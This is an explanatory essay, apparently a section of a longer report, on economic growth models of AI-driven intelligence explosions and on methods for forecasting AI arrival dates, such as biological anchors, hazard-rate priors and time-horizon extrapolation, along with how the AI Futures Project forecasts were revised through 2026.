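A is the level of technology. In models of AI research, it usually stands for the quality of the software, such as how much useful work algorithms do with a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, and θ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, if L stays the same.

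With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows. If the number of researchers L grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology A settles at (λ/β)n, the rate at which the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty. The ratio r = λ/β is thus the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

AI changes the outcome by making L depend on A. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so L = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

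growth rate of A = θk^λ · A^(λ−β).

If r is below 1, the exponent λ − β is negative and the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is hyperbolic.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. How quickly the next doublings come depends on how many papers each one takes.

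| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 | Growth fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | Exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | Infinite after 8 months |

Research gets harder in every row, but in the last row each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the one before, while the number of AI researchers doubles.

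### A smooth curve that reaches infinity

Write ε for λ − β, and g for the growth rate when A = 1. The equation is then

dA/dt = g · A^(1+ε).

Dividing by A^(1+ε) and integrating from A = 1 at time zero gives

(1 − A^(−ε)) / ε = gt, so A(t) = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε).

If ε is positive, the expression in brackets reaches zero at t = 1/(εg), and A becomes infinite. With g = 0.5 per year and ε = 0.2, that happens after 10 years.

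| Year | A | Growth rate, per year | Time until A next doubles | A if growth had stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 16 months | 1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 12 months | 2.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 8 months | 12 |
| 8 | 3,125 | 2.5 | 3 months | 55 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 5 | 47 days | 90 |
| 9.9 | 10 billion | 50 | 5 days | 141 |

This curve is smooth at every moment before year 10, so expecting progress to stay smooth is not a reason to rule out an explosion. After two years, the curve is only 12% above an ordinary exponential, a gap that could easily be missed in noisy data.

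Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the infinite number of AI researchers as physicists often treat infinities, as a sign that something missing from the model must become dominant before that date. Ord's main candidate is the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. The differential equation assumes that every gain feeds back into research at once, but a developer has to design, train and deploy a better model before it can help. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. With six-month generations, A in the example above is about 2,400 in year 10.

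Growth can reach infinity in a finite period only if generations shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that period. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs doing research double the speed of their own computers in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can shrink towards zero. He suggests instead that growth could speed up as machines replace people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. This could still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, developers would make a decade of progress every year.

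Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If the growth rate is 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. A rising growth rate therefore does not prove that a curve is hyperbolic. Ord goes further and argues that no finite stretch of data can settle whether growth will end in an infinity, because that depends on the entire future curve.

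Whether progress is accelerating or slowing depends on the scale used to measure it, but the date when it becomes infinite is the same on any scale without a ceiling. If A becomes infinite in year 10, so does its logarithm. METR's time horizon, however, could become infinite simply because an AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, while it remained worse than people at other tasks.

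### Has the world economy grown this way?

The idea that technology and the workforce drive each other is older than AI forecasting. Ord describes 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years, the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. This feedback loop is the same one, with human beings as L, and it produces hyperbolic growth.

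In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of estimated world output as a sequence of exponential growth modes. In Hanson's model, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. Growth in each new mode was therefore 140 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. Another speed-up of that size would make the world economy double every nine to sixteen days. This extrapolation rests on two past transitions, a very small sample, and Hanson presented it as only a weak suggestion.

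David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, published a hyperbolic model in 2020. It resembles a random walk with drift, except that the expected growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Roodman fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and the fitted model's median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. He took this as evidence that the world economy may be unstable, but did not expect infinite output.

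The two models differ on whether growth sped up continuously or in a few steps, and the ancient data are too poor to show which is right. There are no records of world output in 5000 BC, so researchers estimate it by multiplying a rough guess at the population by an income near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed this evidence in 2020, argued that the early population figures are too unreliable to establish that growth rose steadily with population before the industrial era. Suppose estimates put the population at 4 million at the start of a 5,000-year period and 8 million at the end. If the first figure could be wrong by a factor of two, the population may have doubled twice or not grown at all.

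Recent data are much more reliable, and they don't fit a hyperbola. World output has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s. A common explanation is that people in richer countries began having fewer children, so better technology no longer automatically produced more researchers. AI could restore that link, since a developer can immediately turn better software into more AI researchers. Economic history therefore makes the feedback loop plausible, but forecasters need evidence from AI research to estimate how strong it would be in AI.

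### Forethought's estimate of r

Eth and Davidson made such an estimate for the research organisation Forethought. They ask whether software improvements alone could keep accelerating, assuming that AI can do every task in AI software research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress would speed up at first whatever the value of r, because L would jump. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency, which they think was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. After that, r determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

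Estimates of r come from comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In Epoch AI's data on image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, efficiency grew by 28% a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4.

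Those figures leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which Eth and Davidson think could double r. New capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips is fixed. They put the chance of a software explosion under these conditions at 30–60%.

The measurements alone don't justify much confidence that r is above 1. The image recognition data are compatible with values above and below 1, and the later adjustments, up by as much as a factor of four and then down by half, are judgements. More recent estimates support an r above 1 slightly better. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, cite central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

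Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast an explosion could be. Averaging the estimates for the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. By the same calculation, software quality becomes infinite after 19 months.

But λ = 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's theory, λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same gives β = 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months. Forecasting a date therefore requires both λ and β, since their ratio determines whether growth explodes and how quickly it does so depends on their difference.

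Most estimates of r also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They track the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the computation needed to run the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relies mainly on data about running models. It estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold. That gives r = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data barely favour an explosion over a fade.

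Software progress can be fast even as it fades. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Developers would probably also keep buying chips. If the stock of chips grows at rate h and r is below 1, the growth rate of software settles at h · r/(1 − r). This equals the growth rate of the hardware when r is 0.5 and is four times that rate when r is 0.8.

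*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. It uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so r is only 0.31 and a closed feedback loop would fade quickly. But if AI made research effort grow fivefold every year for a decade, technology would become about 50 times as productive, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

### Can progress continue on the same chips?

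Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to run AI, and past estimates of r come from years when the supply of chips was growing fast. Each increase let researchers try algorithms that work only at larger scales, so they may have been finding the easiest ideas at each new scale, which they couldn't do with a fixed stock of chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could learn more from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's performance. They could design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as better prompts and tools for existing models.

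These replies work only if small experiments remain informative. If the best model keeps growing, and researchers can learn how to improve it only from experiments on models nearly as large, efficiency gains go into larger experiments rather than more of them. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem, which is one reason their lower estimate of r extends down to 0.5. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows how large a useful experiment has to be.

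Training time is another obstacle, because developers currently take months to train a leading model and AI researchers can't use it until it exists, however many of them there are. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, the total never exceeds eight months, however many runs there are. At 90%, the limit is 20 months. Davidson estimates elsewhere that retraining would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long, but would not block it.

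Ord's objection applies here, since training runs presumably can't shrink for ever, and a minimum length would rule out an infinity. But the minimum may be too short to offer much protection. If no run could take less than a week, the sequence that begins with a two-month run would reach that minimum after eight runs, or about seven months. Developers would then train a new generation every week, leaving society very little time to react to each new model.

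### How much do the remaining human tasks matter?

So far, we have assumed that AI does all of the research. If people still do part of it, the outcome depends on how well AI can make up for slow human work by doing more of the other tasks. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so extra output on one task is useless without more of the others. The higher σ is, the more easily one task can replace another.

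Suppose that AI makes people g times as productive on tasks that used to take a share s of their time, and that they then divide their time as well as possible. Their total output rises by a factor of

U = [s · g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1)),

or g^s if σ is exactly 1. The table takes the case in which AI helps with half of the work.

| σ | U if that half becomes 100 times faster | U if it becomes infinitely fast |
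|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 50.5 | No limit |

With σ = 0.5, if AI can do half the work of research, even infinitely fast AI makes research only four times as productive, because people still have to do the other half. Economists call this drag from slowly improving tasks the Baumol effect. Increasing AI's speedup from 100 times to infinity raises output only from 3.3 to 4 times its original level. Automating more tasks raises the limit, which is (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), where s is the share of the work AI can do. The limit rises from 4 to 100 when AI can do 90% of the work, and to 10,000 at 99%.

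*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses this to derive conditions for an explosion that don't require full automation. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks limit the pace of research, whereas if AI only becomes able to do more tasks, a fixed number of AI researchers must divide their time among more of them.

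To measure how fast the human share is shrinking, the paper combines METR's time horizons and task lengths. It estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. On that basis, the return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations, but the paper says this is not the probability of an explosion.

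The estimate for capability is probably too optimistic. METR chose its tasks to test AI, so their lengths needn't match how AI researchers spend their time. The calculation also assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, but GPT-5 consistently failed at some tasks close to its horizon. If AI can't do some short tasks that require judgement, a longer horizon won't change that, and with σ below 1 those tasks will eventually limit the whole process.

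Limited computing power for experiments can cause the same difficulty even after AI does all the thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if σ between research labour and computing power is below 1, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. But in that case a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without AI. Estimates of this σ range from almost no substitution to easy substitution, so they don't yet settle whether the ceiling exists.

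### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate AI's effect on research by asking how much more research that increase represents.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If σ is 1, which the AI Futures Project roughly assumes for labour and computing power in its model, output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83. Unlike the results in the table above, this answer hardly depends on σ, because Kwa starts from the amount of code produced, which also reflects how researchers changed the way they spend their time.

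| σ | Coding speed-up needed to explain the data | Time now spent coding | Rise in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers spend less of their time coding as AI speeds it up. They then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If the two are easy to substitute, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

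The data also rule out σ = 0, provided that the extra code is useful. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, researchers who no longer spent time coding could at most double their other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5. This is evidence against the most severe bottleneck within a researcher's job, but it doesn't bear on whether research labour can substitute for computing power.

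The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa uses the central estimate of 1.8, assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets a rise in researcher output of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Under the more sceptical assumption that AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has almost no value, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the square-root formula gives a rise in output of only 1.6 times. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

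Progress speeds up by less than researcher output does, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed of progress grows as researcher output to the power of 0.55. A 2.5-fold rise in output would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold rise. The 1.7 figure happens to match the contribution from AI implied by METR's later investigation at Anthropic.

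### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

To predict whether AI progress will sustain itself, one needs to know how much more the next model will help with research, not just how much AI helps today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it four times as productive.

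By this measure, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been increasing.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it needn't, mainly because ideas get harder to find. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Even if a machine can do all the research, each improvement may take more resources than it returns.

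The loop could also weaken as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues list possible shortages of human judgement, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Any of these could matter little today but a great deal after several more doublings, so a value of r measured now can't guarantee that an explosion, once begun, will go far. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall, but see no good reason for it to fall just as AI reaches human level.

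The equation itself has worked for decades of gradual growth in human research, but it may fail when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold in a year. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than explosive growth. Some problems can also only be solved one after another, however many researchers are available.

An explosion in AI software may also affect the economy much less than it affects AI benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI's narrow capabilities could become extraordinary while its broad ones improve little. Factories, clinical trials and power stations still take time to build or run, so the Baumol effect could keep economic growth modest even while AI research accelerates.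 If a forecaster defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, the feedback loop might therefore end well before AI meets that definition.

Better data on the rate of efficiency progress could narrow the disagreement about AI research. In the simulations of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies hold most of the data that could improve them.

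## How is a curve turned into an arrival date, and how accurate have the dates been?

A forecaster can measure how fast AI is improving, but predicting an arrival date also requires knowing how much further it has to improve. Nobody has observed the amount of computation, the time horizon or the revenue at which AI becomes transformative, so every method has to estimate or assume that level.

The simplest example extrapolates revenue. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and that revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy, at the end of 2031. It would reach a tenth of that only 20 months sooner, so the exact threshold hardly affects the date. The date depends almost entirely on growth continuing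 at the same pace, and every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off.

### Computation compared with the brain

The best-known early method took the level from biology. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made several guesses, called biological anchors, at how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain. Some started from the brain's computation and varied how far ahead the AI would need to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Cotra took a weighted average of the guesses and extrapolated effective compute until it reached them. The median date was about 2050.

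That date now looks much too late to most people in the field. Scott Alexander, drawing on a review by John Crox, tried to find the forecast's mistake in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for chip spending and chip prices were fairly close. The big error was in algorithms, which became about 200% more efficient each year instead of the 30% she had forecast.

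Alexander puts the distance that AI had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table divides that distance by different growth rates, starting in 2020.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute, per year | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 3.6-fold | 21.6 years | about 2042 |
| Same, but algorithms improve 68% a year | 4.7-fold | 18 years | 2038 |
| Same, but algorithms improve 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 years | 2033 |
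| Measured growth in everything | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years | about 2032 |

The calculation holds growth constant and uses a single value for the requirement, so its first date is earlier than Cotra's median. But it shows that most of the error came from the growth rate. Even at Cotra's growth rate, an error of a factor of 100 in the requirement would have moved the date by less than four years.

The 68% in the second row comes from the main study available to Cotra, which compared six image-recognition programs and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lowered the rate because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than general ability. Alexander thinks Cotra should have raised it, since later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more easy gains remain. Cotra had warned that this part of the model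 received the least work.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if this number had been right. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose because there was only one usable study. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision, which moved the median to 2040, made about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The revision shows that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date, but not that social pressure decided which version Cotra published.

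*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the anchors themselves. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematode worms, which have little to do with how hard it is to build a mind. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The essay compares this to an economist's growth forecast that averages in the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens. This criticism of the averaging is fair, because two absurd estimates that happen to cancel don't support the one in the middle. However, the growth rate, rather than the averaging, explains why the date was wrong.

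Tom Davidson published a version of the model in 2023 that added feedback from AI research and gave a date of 2043. Crox found that it gives 2030 with the measured growth rates. Alexander is encouraged that this matches current opinion, but current opinion may be wrong too. Nobody can check the requirement for transformative AI until someone builds it.

### A hazard rate instead of a curve

Davidson had earlier tried to forecast AGI while assuming almost nothing about how close it was. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method, which treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster starts with a guess at that chance and lowers it after each year without AGI. This gives a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives next year if it hasn't arrived yet.

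If the chance in the first year is 1/k, then in the standard version of the model the chance after n failures is

1/(k + n),

and the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m/(k + n + m − 1).

The classic rule for events that have never happened, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, sets k to 2. Applied in 1956, when AI research began as a field, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore looked at how long other ambitious projects had taken, such as difficult technologies and famous mathematical conjectures, and chose a much lower starting chance. His central estimate with calendar years as trials is 4% by 2036. With 65 failures up to 2021, that implies a k of about 300. (Epoch AI's summary gives 4% as the first-year chance itself, but that would mean a 14% chance by 2036.)

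Besides a calendar year, a trial can be defined as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, which gives a central estimate of 8%, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI, which gives 15%. Davidson weights the three definitions equally and arrives at about 8% overall.

Nobody can score that forecast before 2036, but Davidson acknowledges that the method leaves out evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. With calendar years as trials, the five years after 2021 count only as five more failures, so the yearly chance falls from 1 in 365 to 1 in 370 despite AI's progress in that time. The method is a reasonable starting point for someone who has no such evidence, and it shows that decades of failure alone don't justify confidence that AGI is far away.

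### Extending the time horizon to a threshold

METR's time horizon made it possible to measure distance in tasks instead of computation. If the horizon today is H₀ and the milestone requires H*, the number of doublings still needed is

n = log₂(H*/H₀).

If each doubling takes d months, the milestone arrives after nd months. If the first takes d months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, it arrives after

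d(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α

months. With d = 4 and α = 0.1, this is 40(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is below 40 however large n is. The table starts from a horizon of four hours and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 5.4 | 22 months | 17 months |
| 1 working year | 9.0 | 36 months | 24 months |
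| 10 working years | 12.3 | 49 months | 29 months |
| 100 working years | 15.6 | 62 months | 32 months |
| 1 million working years | 28.9 | 116 months | 38 months |

The last column assumes that doublings keep getting shorter. On that assumption, the milestone will arrive within 40 months whatever it requires.

The AI Futures Project used such a curve for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and about as much to an ordinary exponential. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling took 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the rest of the model could then make little difference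 to the forecast. Someone on Reddit had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Another part of the model represented AI speeding up AI research. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at 3–30%.

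Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal $500 for them. They agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but argued that a forecast should include important effects even without data to measure them, since leaving an effect out amounts to assuming it is zero. They also said that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would still be more than 10% likely without the built-in acceleration. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* partly agrees with them, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

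Both sides have a point, but a forecaster who adds an unmeasured effect should at least vary its size. The original model fixed the reduction at 10%. For the one-working-year threshold in the table above, a 5% reduction gives 30 months and a 15% reduction gives 20.

The case for shorter doublings is that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. The forecasters conceded that this may not follow, because METR measures whether an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person, so even a superhuman AI could have a finite horizon. titotal sees no reason to expect an infinite one. Cotra makes a better argument in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), observing that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. A team can usefully split a month-long project, but not an hour of debugging.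 An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months.

### Is the threshold or the slope more uncertain?

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether full automation of coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or 10.2 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the arrival dates differ by 41 months.

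Uncertainty about the slope is about as large. Going from a one-hour horizon to a threshold of one working year takes 11 doublings, which is 39 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and 77 months at its original estimate of seven, a difference of about three years. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings left, so it matters more for distant thresholds. But forecasters can correct their estimate of the slope as new models come out, while they can't check their choice of threshold until AI reaches it.

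A revision in April 2026 shows both effects. As Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new data showed faster growth. He also lowered the threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Starting again from one hour, a constant doubling time gives these waits:

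| Threshold | 5.5 months per doubling | 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 working year | 60 months | 44 months |

The change of slope brings the date forward by 19 months on its own, and the change of threshold by 9. Kokotajlo's actual median comes from his full model, which includes much more than this formula, and it moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

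The shape of the curve can matter as much as either number. In December, AI Futures Project reported that replacing Kokotajlo's accelerating curve with a plain exponential moved the forecast date for full coding automation five years later, to 2034. Then shortening the doubling time to about four months brought the date forward to 2030.

### How one forecast moved in a year

These dates come from the AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025. It first predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. It then predicts how quickly AI will acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have as much research taste as the best human researcher and would make a company's human researchers unnecessary.

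The new model initially moved the dates later. With Lifland's central settings, it forecast superhuman coding in December 2031, whereas the old model's accelerating curve had forecast January 2027. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model had implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the computation needed for experiments, and revising other settings added about a year each. The corrections therefore moved the forecast more than new data did, which supports titotal's view that the earlier dates depended on weak modelling.

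During 2026 the dates moved earlier again. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

| Published | What set the threshold | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizon | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Time horizon | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Coding speed-up, time horizon and revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians hide a great deal of uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

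The main addition in August was coding speed-up, the factor by which AI makes programmers faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adopted it because nobody knows which time horizon is enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one is. In a simple version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If the speed-up is u today and must reach U, and the excess over one doubles every d months, the wait is

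d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Raising U to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, so the threshold matters much less than it did with time horizons. But the starting point, u, is now in doubt. A METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13.

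The three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had applied the methods, but the same forecasters chose the settings for all three and used the same model for everything else.

In November 2026, METR's investigation at Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor that high by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

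They reached the new date in several ways. One was to keep only the simulations in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median date of February 2027, just three months later. Also requiring a contribution of 1.2 in May gave a later date, because progress in the remaining simulations had been accelerating more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In one of them, research taste keeps improving at its recent pace and still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027, so the revised forecast doesn't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion.

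Filtering simulations to match a surprising observation works if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. But this model gave the observation a chance of less than 4%, so the structure may be wrong too, and filtering can't fix that. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They also relied heavily on one uncertain estimate, and at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, not 1.7.

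### Do these horizons describe real work?

Ramez Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google directly challenge such forecasts, because they show horizons on real work that are a small fraction of those extrapolated from benchmarks. The gap is even larger for the original *AI 2027* scenario. Naam calculates that its horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. He blames the gap between benchmarks and real work on evaluators' need for tasks that a computer can score, which favours tidy problems.

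A factor of 111 is 6.8 doublings, or about two years at METR's latest pace. But delaying the forecasts by two years would partly count the same problem twice. According to titotal, Lifland set the threshold for superhuman coding in *AI 2027* at a time horizon of ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work, while a colleague set it at a month and a half. The higher threshold is 80 times the lower one, so it already allows for most of the gap that Naam found. His figures are a much bigger problem for the lower threshold, and for the assumption that a one-year benchmark horizon means AI can do a year of someone's job.

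Naam also responds to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied. The objection matters because the arrival date depends on when the first company automates research, and the November forecast relies mainly on evidence from Anthropic. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's models have much longer horizons on real work or the same gap.

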